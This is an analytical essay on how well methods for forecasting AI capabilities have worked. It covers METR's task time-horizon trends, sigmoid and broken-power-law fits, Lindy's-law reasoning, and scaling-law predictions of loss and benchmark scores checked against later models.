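METR's best-known result is a straight-line fit to the logarithm of the task time horizon. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They added that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". Ho and colleagues put the faster rate at a doubling every four months.

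The line with a seven-month doubling time was fitted to six years of data, and the line with a four-month doubling time to little more than one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. METR also rejected a logistic curve because growth showed no sign of slowing. These comparisons were based on fit to existing data, so a forecaster couldn't use them to determine which of the two exponential rates would continue.

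The table below extends both rates from one hour in March 2025. One hour is METR's revised estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Date | Model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours, later revised to 3.6 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.8 hours, later revised to 5.3 |
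| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0 hours | 6.7 hours | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | 7.2 hours | 32 hours | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

The seven-month line was too low every time, and the gap widened. For February 2026, Cotra gives a very wide 95% confidence interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, but it still excludes the line's 3 hours. By November 2026 the line was too low by a factor of almost four, and it wouldn't reach that month's 27 hours until the end of 2027.

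The four-month line came much closer. On METR's original tasks, it was almost exactly right for GPT-5, and its forecast for November 2026 was about 20% too high. These results are better evidence than a backtest because both rates were on record before any of these models came out. But METR presented the seven-month rate as its main finding and the acceleration only as a possibility, so crediting METR for the four-month line means choosing the better of the two rates after seeing the results.

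The uncertainty range around the old trend did not include this faster growth. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2019 is 162 to 223 days, but growth from 1 hour to 27 hours in twenty months means a doubling about every 128 days. The interval reflects uncertainty about the average past rate and doesn't allow for a change in that rate.

Forecasters can reduce the error by restarting the line from the latest record. Cotra calculated that, at the long-run rate, Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon would grow to slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Extending the same rate from March 2025 gives only 8 hours. Restarting corrects the level but leaves the slope too shallow, so the forecast starts to fall behind again.

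### The effect of new tasks

The last row of the table needs more caution than the others because METR had changed its tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, obtained the 27-hour figure on a new set that includes much longer tasks. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on the old set.

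The old set was already running out of hard tasks in February. Cotra reports that it had 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than 8 hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model fails so few tasks, small changes in its results can move the estimate by many hours.

METR's smaller revision in January 2026 had already enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for the strongest models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimated times for the rest.

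With METR's new tasks, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, while the one since 2019 stayed at 196 days. The longer-run figure didn't change partly because METR kept the old values for models from before 2023 instead of rerunning them. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

The change in November 2026 was larger, and combining the old and new figures is misleading. Growth from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would mean a doubling every 7.7 months, which would suggest that progress had slowed sharply, but Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, 27 hours in November implies about 5 hours in February, less than half the estimate on the old tasks. The old estimate may have been too high, or the new tasks may be harder for models than their length suggests.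 In either case, the four-month line's forecast of 32 hours is close to the estimate of 27 partly by coincidence, because the two are on different scales. The failure of the seven-month line is much better established, since results on the old tasks had already shown it by February.

ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, suggests that the slope of METR's trend is more reliable than its level. It treated the human completion times as uncertain, and doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant. The task time horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ. Such an error would multiply every horizon by the same factor, moving the whole line up or down without changing its slope. At a doubling every four months, a factor of 2.3 amounts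 to almost five months of progress. The slope could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the human times for long tasks would then be too short relative to the others.

The trend also covers only tasks that can be scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR tried models on tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Extending the trend doesn't predict when models will succeed at work like this, even if it accurately forecasts the next result on software tasks.

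## Sigmoid curves fitted before the midpoint is known

Straight lines on a logarithmic scale rise indefinitely, and a common objection is that no growth lasts forever. A sigmoid forecast includes the levelling-off, but the forecaster has to know or estimate the height of the ceiling, and early scores contain very little information about it.

### Why early scores don't reveal the ceiling

With a floor f and a ceiling c, the logistic curve is

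p(t) = f + (c − f) / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

Here k is the steepness and t₀ is the midpoint, the date when the score is halfway between the floor and the ceiling. The midpoint is also the inflection point, where the curve is steepest and growth begins to slow.

Suppose the floor is zero. Well before the midpoint, the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the formula is approximately

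p(t) ≈ c · e^(−kt₀) · e^(kt),

which is exponential growth at rate k. The ceiling and the midpoint matter only through the product c · e^(−kt₀). A forecaster can double the ceiling, move the midpoint later by (ln 2)/k, and get almost the same early curve. The only clue to the ceiling is how far the score falls short of the exponential, and that shortfall, as a fraction, is exactly p/c. If the ceiling is 100%, a score of 5% is about a quarter of a percentage point below the exponential, which is far less than the noise on most benchmarks.

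The table shows two logistic curves that start at 2.0% and reach 13.1% after a year, and an exponential through the same two scores.

| Month | Ceiling of 50% | Ceiling of 100% | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 5.4% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| 12 | 13.1% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| 18 | 25.5% | 29.1% | 33.5% |
| 24 | 37.6% | 52.7% | 85.8% |
| 36 | 48.1% | 89.2% | 562% |

In the first year, the two logistic curves stay within about 0.2 points of each other. On a test with 500 questions, the standard error of a 13% score is 1.5 points, so nobody could tell the curves apart by fitting that year's scores. The curves differ by 15 points at month 24 and by 41 points at month 36.

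*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why sigmoids are hard to fit to early data. A sigmoid combines a growth term with a damping term that slows growth near the ceiling. Early data can be used to estimate the growth rate but contain almost no information about the damping. The logistic curve assumes that damping increases in proportion to the level reached, but in other processes growth might be purely exponential up to half the ceiling and slow down only after that. Even infinitely many noise-free scores from the lower half of such a curve would fit any higher ceiling as well as the true one.

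### When the ceiling is known

On a test scored from 0 to 100%, the forecaster knows roughly where the curve must end. Fixing the floor and ceiling leaves only the steepness and the midpoint to estimate, which is the same as fitting a straight line to the logits. In the example, a known ceiling of 100% rules out the 50% column, and the forecast for month 24 is about 53%.

That forecast is still imprecise. If the forecaster has only the scores for months 0, 6 and 12 on a 500-question test, sampling noise alone gives the forecast for month 24 a standard error of about 11 points. Most of that error comes from the first score, because 2% of 500 questions is only ten correct answers.

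The ceiling may also be less certain than it looks. Assuming a ceiling of 100% for FrontierMath in 2025, when it was really about 57%, was nearly the same mistake as using the table's 100% column when the 50% column is right.

Even if the ceiling is correct, a fitted logistic curve can be wrong about how quickly scores approach it. The upper half of a logistic curve mirrors the lower half, but real scores may not be symmetric. Sandberg and colleagues plot curves that share a ceiling and are identical up to the midpoint, then approach the ceiling at very different speeds. Scores could easily approach the ceiling slowly on a benchmark with a long tail of very hard tasks.

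They also discuss a rule of thumb from epidemic forecasting, that predictions become reliable once the level passes a third of the ceiling. They would consider trusting the rule only where independent evidence establishes the ceiling, and perhaps only if the forecaster also knows whether the curve is symmetrical. Under this rule, a forecaster would have to wait until month 19 to predict the 100% curve, four months before its midpoint.

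### When the fit has to supply the ceiling

The task time horizon has no known maximum, so fitting a sigmoid to it requires estimating the ceiling from the data. Sandberg and colleagues found that such fits tend to put the inflection point close to the date of the forecast and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Their main historical example is oil. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production has kept rising. A paper from July 2020 predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, and the actual number had passed ten times that by September 2021.

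Their simulation makes the ceiling look easier to estimate than it is. They drew five noisy points from the lower half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. But their method assumed from the start that the ceiling was between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value, which a forecaster with real data would not know.

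Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth meets strong resistance early. They also mention a technique from the forecaster Theodore Modis, who fits the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeps the highest ceiling. Both methods correct for the usual tendency to underestimate the ceiling, but neither adds information about where it is.

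### A sigmoid fitted to METR's estimates

The clearest recent test began in February 2026, when Ge, Bastani and Bastani, in *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's estimates for 15 frontier models. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth was already slowing. On the fitted data, the typical error was about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 minutes for METR's exponential (mean squared errors of 27 and 340).

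Kwa and colleagues had also tried sigmoids in the original METR paper and, according to Ge and colleagues, had found inflection points far in the future. Fits can disagree like this when the midpoint is not yet known. METR gives this problem as a reason for not using a logistic curve at all, because small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings) when only the left side of the curve is visible.

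A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the inflection point gives a rough estimate of the ceiling the sigmoid implied. METR's estimates for the record-setting models on either side of June 2025 were 94 minutes for o3 in April and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July. Doubling these gives a ceiling of roughly 190 to 220 minutes. Refitting a logistic curve to METR's values with the midpoint fixed at 6 June gives about 210 minutes, or three and a half hours. The table compares this refitted curve with the models that came next.

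| Model | Release | Refitted sigmoid | METR's estimate, old tasks | METR's estimate, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 2.9 hours | None | 6.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | None | About 12 hours |

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.8 hours, which is above the sigmoid's ceiling, and it came from the same tasks as the sigmoid's data. This wasn't strictly a failed prediction, since METR published the estimate on 19 December 2025, before the paper came out. But the fit can't have included it, because a curve that reached 4.8 hours in November would not have had its inflection point in June. METR (2026) lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% in a March correction, but even the full 20% would leave Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.9 hours.

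The change of tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, so the ceiling should be raised by the same proportion for the other two models, which gives 5.4 hours. GPT-5.2's estimate exceeded that, and Claude Opus 4.6's was more than double it.

METR's seven-month exponential did no better at first, and its forecasts for November 2025 and February 2026 were slightly below the sigmoid's. The sigmoid reflected the faster growth of 2025, which the long-run exponential averages out, but it leveled off too soon. For November 2026, the exponential's forecast is higher, at 7.2 hours compared with the sigmoid's 3.5, while METR's estimate for the best public models, on yet another set of tasks, was up to 27 hours.

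The choice of error measure also explains part of the gap between 27 and 340. Squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the most recent models, because the early ones had task time horizons of seconds or a few minutes. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally at every level. The refitted sigmoid puts GPT-4 at under half a minute, while METR estimates about five minutes, but this more than tenfold error barely affects the total squared error in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested all their curves on the same data they had fitted.

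They also proposed a more complex model, in which capability is the product of base ability and reasoning ability, each improving at its own rate. They proved that this model, too, supports an inflection point in the near future. The proof assumes that the components multiply, which they say needs much more validation. The model also has only two components, and a third that was still improving would delay the plateau.

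Ge and colleagues' stated aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to establish a forecast of their own, and they called for checks of the competing curves against new data. The outcome supports their general point, since a curve with less than a tenth of the exponential's in-sample error was wrong about the next record. But their specific claim that the inflection point had already passed was wrong.

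### Four curves that fit equally well

A Bayesian reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, avoids choosing a single curve. It gives each AI model an ability score and each task a difficulty, which rises with the logarithm of human completion time but can vary between tasks of the same length. It then assumes that ability follows one of four curves over time:

- a straight line, which means exponential growth in the task time horizon;
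- a quadratic, which means accelerating growth;
- a power law, which can speed up or slow down;
- a saturating S-curve with a ceiling on ability.

All four curves fit METR's revised data about equally well. On a standard score for how well a curve predicts individual data points left out of the fit, the four were within about 6 points of one another. Adding METR's older results, which go back to 2019, reduced the spread to about 3 points, so the longer series didn't help distinguish the curves. The scores come from ordinary cross-validation, so their similarity doesn't mean that the curves would forecast equally well.

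The curves' forecasts can't all be correct. The table shows when each curve reaches task time horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
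| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The three curves without a ceiling reach one-month tasks within ten months of each other, but their dates for 125-year tasks span two and a half years. Whether there is a ceiling matters more than either difference. Each interval assumes that its own curve is right, so it leaves out the largest source of uncertainty. The reanalysis notes that the intervals are too narrow even on that assumption, because it treats the human completion times as exact.

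The fitted power law accelerated slightly, which is some evidence against a gradual slowdown that had already begun but doesn't rule out one that starts later. The reanalysis also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date, and the data barely changed the estimate of that date from the one implied by the initial assumptions. A forecaster who chooses any of these curves therefore relies mainly on prior beliefs about how AI progress works.

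Kinniment and colleagues found continued rapid growth in November 2026, which is evidence against a plateau at a few hours. But a saturating curve with a ceiling well above 27 hours would also fit their results.

### Forecasting from the age of a trend

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls Ge and colleagues' forecast the worst example of predicting a plateau too early. He accepts that all exponential growth eventually levels off, but argues that this is no reason to expect it to level off now. When nobody understands a process well enough to model it, he recommends Lindy's law, under which a trend will typically last about as long again as it already has. The reasoning is that someone who observes a trend at a random moment is unlikely to be seeing it just before it ends.

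Under the usual form of the law, a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of T/(T + s) of lasting at least s more. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so T was seven years when he wrote. The median forecast is therefore another seven years, and the probability that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

The estimated chance that the trend will change shape within two years depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017, lowers it to 18%. But he also describes the relevant period as the time since the trend last changed shape, and Epoch AI found a change in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Counting from April 2024 raises the chance to 49%.

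The law also doesn't predict the direction of the change. At the start of 2024, the trend that began in 2019 was about five years old, so the law gave a 17% chance of a change within a year. The trend did change that year, by accelerating. The 22% is therefore the chance of any change in the trend, and the chance of a plateau must be lower.

A backtest can't do much to confirm the law. The median forecast puts a trend's end too early throughout the first half of the trend's life and too late throughout the second. A tester who spaces forecast origins evenly over a completed trend will therefore find the median too early exactly half the time, whatever the trend is. This result follows from arithmetic and provides no evidence about AI.

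The law also can't be used to estimate a ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues note that similar reasoning can apply, with caution, to the date of an inflection point if the starting date is known. It fails for the level because a sigmoid spends most of its time near the floor or the ceiling. The current level is therefore least likely to be halfway up, so the law doesn't support the common estimate of a ceiling at twice the current level.

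Alexander's historical examples are also one-sided. They include United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to flatten out, and repeated forecasts that growth in solar power would stop. He chose them because they failed, so they show that people can predict a plateau too early many times in a row, but not how often such predictions are wrong. He also gives a case where a plateau did arrive, the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 km/h since ramjets reached their limit and nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster.

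An engineer could have predicted that limit from the engine's design. Alexander argues that people who predict a plateau in AI should similarly explain what will cause it, for example by modelling how fast data centres grow and algorithms improve. Sandberg and colleagues also consider knowledge of the underlying process the main remedy for bad sigmoid forecasts. Relying on such knowledge seems a sounder default than using any particular number from Lindy's law.

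### Broken power laws

Another objection is that sigmoids have the wrong shape. In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Ethan Caballero argued, in response to a set of sigmoids fitted to benchmark scores against training compute, that such curves extrapolate the performance of neural networks inaccurately. He recommended a "broken neural scaling law" instead. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and a broken one bends smoothly from one slope to another. With a single break, the error rate E at compute x is

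E = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Here a is the error that remains however much compute developers use, and b sets the scale. The break is at d, where the slope changes from −c₀ to −(c₀ + c₁), and f determines how gradual the change is. Each further break adds three parameters.

A sigmoid is a special case of this formula. Setting a and c₀ to 0, b to 1 and c₁ to 1/f gives

E = 1 / (1 + (x/d)^(1/f)),

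which is a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute. On that curve, the score leaves the floor at the same rate at which the error later shrinks towards zero. The broken power law allows the two rates to differ. If the error shrinks in proportion to compute, ten times the compute cuts it to a tenth, but with half that slope it falls only to about a third. So Caballero's objection amounts to saying that the climb away from the floor is a poor guide to the approach to the ceiling, which is plausible.

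The forecaster who had fitted the sigmoids replied that benchmark scores looked much too noisy to extrapolate a line from the last few points. The parameter counts support this reply, since a broken power law with one break has six parameters and a logistic curve with a known floor and ceiling has two. On a benchmark with eight frontier scores, there would be only two more scores than parameters in the broken power law, so it would fit much of the noise as if it were signal.

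More data from before the break wouldn't help much, because the slope after the break has little effect on earlier scores. As a compromise, the forecaster suggested fitting a simple power law only to scores above about 50%. This avoids assuming that the upper part of the curve mirrors the lower part, but nobody can use it until models have passed the midpoint.

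## Forecasts from training compute

Lukas Finnveden drew the curves that Caballero criticised, and plotted them against training compute instead of time. These forecasts assume that developers will keep getting the same ability from a given amount of compute, so better training methods will make the forecasts too pessimistic.

### From compute to loss to score

Most compute forecasts first predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and then predict the benchmark score from the loss. A model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 2 nats, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about e^(−2), or 14%.

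In the most widely used formula, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, describe, a model with N parameters trained on D tokens has a loss of

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of text. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, and they shrink as the model gets larger and is trained on more data. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to train a larger model on less data. With the best split between size and data, the two terms stay in a fixed proportion, and the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

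The Chinchilla paper estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, α at 0.34, B at 410.7 and β at 0.28. With these values, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, has a predicted reducible loss of 0.31 nats and a total loss of 2.00. PaLM, a 2022 Google model with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, has a reducible loss of 0.23 and a total of 1.92. PaLM used eight times as much compute as GPT-3, yet its predicted total loss is only 4% lower. Ten times the compute, split optimally between parameters and tokens, cuts the reducible loss by about 30%.

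The forecaster converts the predicted loss to a score by fitting a curve, usually a sigmoid, to the losses and scores of existing models and reading off the score at the predicted loss. The compute figure, the predicted loss and the conversion can each be wrong. The conversion is usually the least reliable step, but a small error in the predicted loss can also cause a large error in the score.

### Errors in the predicted loss

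Forecasts of the loss can be extremely accurate under controlled conditions. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a suite of models trained with a single recipe, using between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. The Marin team registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance, using 1/300 of the compute of that model's training run. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

*Meta Models* (2026) reports forecasts for seven large Delphi runs from 81 smaller ones. The standard formula missed by 0.149 nats on average, and Marin's own earlier forecast by 0.018. Loss falls so slowly with compute that even small errors in loss correspond to large differences in compute. If the reducible loss is 0.2 nats and falls at Chinchilla's rate, predicting a loss 0.018 nats too high is like underestimating compute by a factor of 1.8, and predicting one 0.149 nats too high is like underestimating it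 by a factor of 38.

Small samples leave a lot of room for extrapolation errors. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for curves that fit each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the curve from the usual fitting procedure. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of the difference arose because the usual procedure doesn't find the best fit. On synthetic data, however, the estimates from two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

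This is much like estimating the ceiling of a sigmoid from early scores. The curve flattens out at the irreducible loss E, and runs with losses far above E contain little information about it. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to several independent samples of 128 runs on small models. The curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of E varied widely, and a long extrapolation depends mostly on E.

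Poorly tuned training runs add a further error, which more data of the same kind won't remove. Developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and small models are especially sensitive to these settings. Lourie and colleagues saw no regular relation between scale and loss when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

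In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than data. This misled the field until 2022, when the Chinchilla paper found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how each team had tuned its small models. Under the Chinchilla law, developers could reach a given loss with less compute, so forecasts from compute that relied on Kaplan's law had been too pessimistic.

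### Errors in the step from loss to score

A lower loss doesn't always bring a higher score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamines an earlier study's results on 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly enough to follow a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and fell, were very noisy, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

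The 39% is a strict count because it excludes tasks with sudden jumps, which can be the steep part of a sigmoid. A forecaster who uses sigmoids could predict scores on some of those tasks, but only once the jump has begun. The share also depends on the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another that offered more answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar.

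Losses are also hard to compare between developers. The 2025 paper compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When it measured the loss on C4, models from both groups with the same loss got the same score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. When it measured the loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which group looked better. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on the loss as a guide to ability only where the training data stay the same. Forecasts about the next frontier model rarely meet that condition, because developers use different data and keep changing it.

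Even with fixed data, the average loss leaves out much of what determines a score. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes that forecasts based on average loss fail because averaging over all tokens hides changes on the few that matter for a task, and because no simple family of curves fits every task. The paper therefore trains a network to predict scores from the losses on individual tokens. Multiple-choice scoring causes another difficulty, which *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) mentions in its review of earlier work. A model gets credit only if the correct option is its most likely one, so its score also depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong option.

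One way to avoid these problems is to skip the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted scores directly to compute with

−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is the score after rescaling so that guessing earns 0. Against the logarithm of compute, this is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at a score of 37%, so it approaches the ceiling more slowly than it leaves the floor. They fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much.

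The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of school science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A broken power law had an average error of 2.5 points but was more accurate on six of the twelve. In a separate comparison, the direct curve missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions that predicted a loss first missed by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the gap to the second fit amplifying the first one's error.

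These results apply to fairly short extrapolations from models that one team trained with one recipe. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted the curve only to models that scored at least 5 points above guessing, and found that fits become brittle below an amount of compute that differs by task. The training data also mattered a great deal, since models trained on C4 alone stayed at the level of guessing on code and mathematics.

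### Finnveden's curves, 2020 to 2023

The longest-running test of compute forecasts began with Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). OpenAI had published benchmark results for eight versions of GPT-3, from very small to full size. Finnveden grouped the benchmarks into eleven categories and rescaled the scores so that random guessing scored 0 and an estimated maximum scored 1. He plotted these scores against each model's loss, fitted straight lines and sigmoids, and used Kaplan's scaling law to convert losses into compute.

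He fixed the midpoint of each sigmoid's range at 50% instead of estimating a ceiling, because all eight models had scored too low to show where the curves would bend. He thought the sigmoids were the more sensible median guess, but expected them to be too low more often than too high because the trend in scores so far looked quite straight.

*PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022) checked the curves against PaLM's scores, and a 2023 follow-up added PaLM-2 and GPT-4. The table shows the two models with the clearest results.

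| Model | Above the trend | On the trend | Below the trend | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | Common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension | Completing passages, Winograd (working out what pronouns refer to), question answering | On the trend |
| GPT-4 (2023) | ARC (school science) | HellaSwag (everyday events) | WinoGrande (harder pronoun questions), DROP (reading and arithmetic) | On the trend |

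The PaLM check is the stronger evidence, because Finnveden had published the method more than a year earlier and the sigmoids used only GPT-3's results. But he judged the match from graphs, and he had to infer PaLM's loss from its size and data because Google hadn't reported it. He also put little weight on the average, because it counted every category equally regardless of how good its benchmarks were.

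The 2023 check tested a revised forecast. Finnveden replaced Kaplan's law with Chinchilla's and included PaLM's results in the fit. Changing the law made the forecast progress faster even before he added new scores. In 2020, he had thought models unlikely to beat many of these benchmarks within the next hundredfold increase in compute. GPT-4 used roughly 60 times as much compute as GPT-3, and he described the four benchmarks he could test it on as almost saturated. That suggests the original forecast was too slow, though four benchmarks out of more than twenty is a small sample.

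Uncertainty about compute also made the test less demanding, because a model can miss the trend noticeably and still appear to be on it if outsiders don't know its compute to within a factor of three or four. Google didn't publish PaLM-2's training compute, so Finnveden estimated from a leak that it was equivalent to between 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. PaLM-2's average was slightly above the trend at the lower figure and slightly below it at the higher one. For GPT-4, he used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

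Being exactly on the trend is also a problem, because training methods had improved since GPT-3 and newer models should have beaten a curve that assumed GPT-3's methods. Finnveden therefore read both results as slightly below what he would have expected. The forecast may have come out right because its sigmoids rose too fast, which made up for leaving out progress in methods.

### Single tasks and averages

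The averages in Finnveden's checks hid some forecasts that were too high and others that were too low. In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), Alyssa Vance looked at individual tasks and found that a task's past gain didn't predict its next one. For each task, she compared the gain from a small model to a medium one with the gain from the medium model to a large one. In one comparison, the three models were a small version of Gopher, a version with 7 billion parameters, and the full version with 280 billion.

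If some tasks were easier for larger models to learn, the two gains should have been correlated. Vance found almost no correlation across the tasks in MMLU or in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection. Gains from Gopher to Chinchilla were no more predictable. For three sizes of PaLM, the first gain explained 4% of the variation in the second. Converting Gopher's scores to logits made no difference.

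Several readers replied that noise could explain the result. The blogger Gwern argued that comparing one pair of models gives a single observation, however many tasks it covers, because each model has quirks that a second training run would change. Task scores are also noisy because many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions. The standard error is 5 points for a score near 50% and about 7 points for a gain between two models.

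Vance answered that pure noise would produce a negative correlation. If the medium model happens to do well on a task, its gain over the small model looks larger and the large model's gain over the medium model looks smaller. She had seen a negative correlation only among the smallest versions of Gopher, which scored close to chance.

A simple model shows how far this answer goes. Suppose each task has its own steady gain from one model to the next, and these gains vary between tasks with variance τ². Suppose also that every score has independent noise with variance σ². The correlation between successive gains is then

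(τ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²).

The correlation is −0.5, as Vance's argument requires, when there are no real differences between tasks, and zero when real differences and noise are equally large. So tasks can improve at quite different rates even when the correlation is zero, as one of the replies pointed out.

Vance thought the two effects were unlikely to cancel every time, but they wouldn't have to cancel exactly. With about 60 tasks, sampling error alone can move a correlation by 0.25 in either direction, so any ratio of τ² to σ² between about 0.4 and 2 could easily have produced a correlation that looked like zero. Chance is a less likely explanation because several comparisons gave the same answer, though they shared models and tasks.

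Another possible explanation doesn't require much noise in the scores. If scores on each task follow a sigmoid with an unpredictable midpoint, and the steep part is short compared with the jump in model size, the first gain is a poor predictor of the second. Scores that have just risen sharply may have no room left to improve, and flat scores may be about to rise. The fortyfold jump from 7 billion to 280 billion parameters is large enough to skip the whole climb on some tasks. More closely spaced models would help, and the small errors that Krajewski and colleagues got with many models from a single recipe support this.

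Average scores are easier to predict than scores on single tasks because independent errors partly cancel. Independent noise of 5 points on each of MMLU's 57 subjects shrinks to 0.7 points in their average. Errors that all tasks share, such as a wrong compute estimate or an improvement in training methods, don't cancel. Suppose forecasts for single tasks are typically off by 10 points and their errors have an average correlation of 0.2. By the formula given earlier for correlated errors, four tasks then count as only 2.5 independent ones. The forecast for their average is typically off by 6.3 points, and the forecast for the average of 20 tasks by 4.9. Adding more tasks can't bring the typical error below 4.5 points.

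An average score that matches the trend is weak evidence about any one benchmark in it. GPT-4's average matched the trend even though three of the four benchmarks did not. A forecaster who needs the score on one benchmark should estimate the likely error from past forecasts of single benchmarks, even if the same method has predicted averages well.

### Whether the same compute keeps buying the same score

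A compute forecast can also fail because the relation between compute and scores changes. Zhang and colleagues measured this directly. They divided openly available models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. For each of the first three periods, they fitted a boundary that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should score below, then tested it on the next period.

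The share of newer models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98% on four of six benchmarks: GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and MUSR (reasoning about long stories). On the hardest level of MATH, newer models beat the old boundary too often, especially in the earliest test. The shift was smaller on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions.

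A 2-point error is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds. The boundary is meant to sit above 98% of newer models, and because that share can't exceed 100%, it can never be more than 2 points too high. If the share is 2 points too low, 4% of newer models beat the boundary, twice as many as intended. Those models also matter most for forecasting the frontier score.

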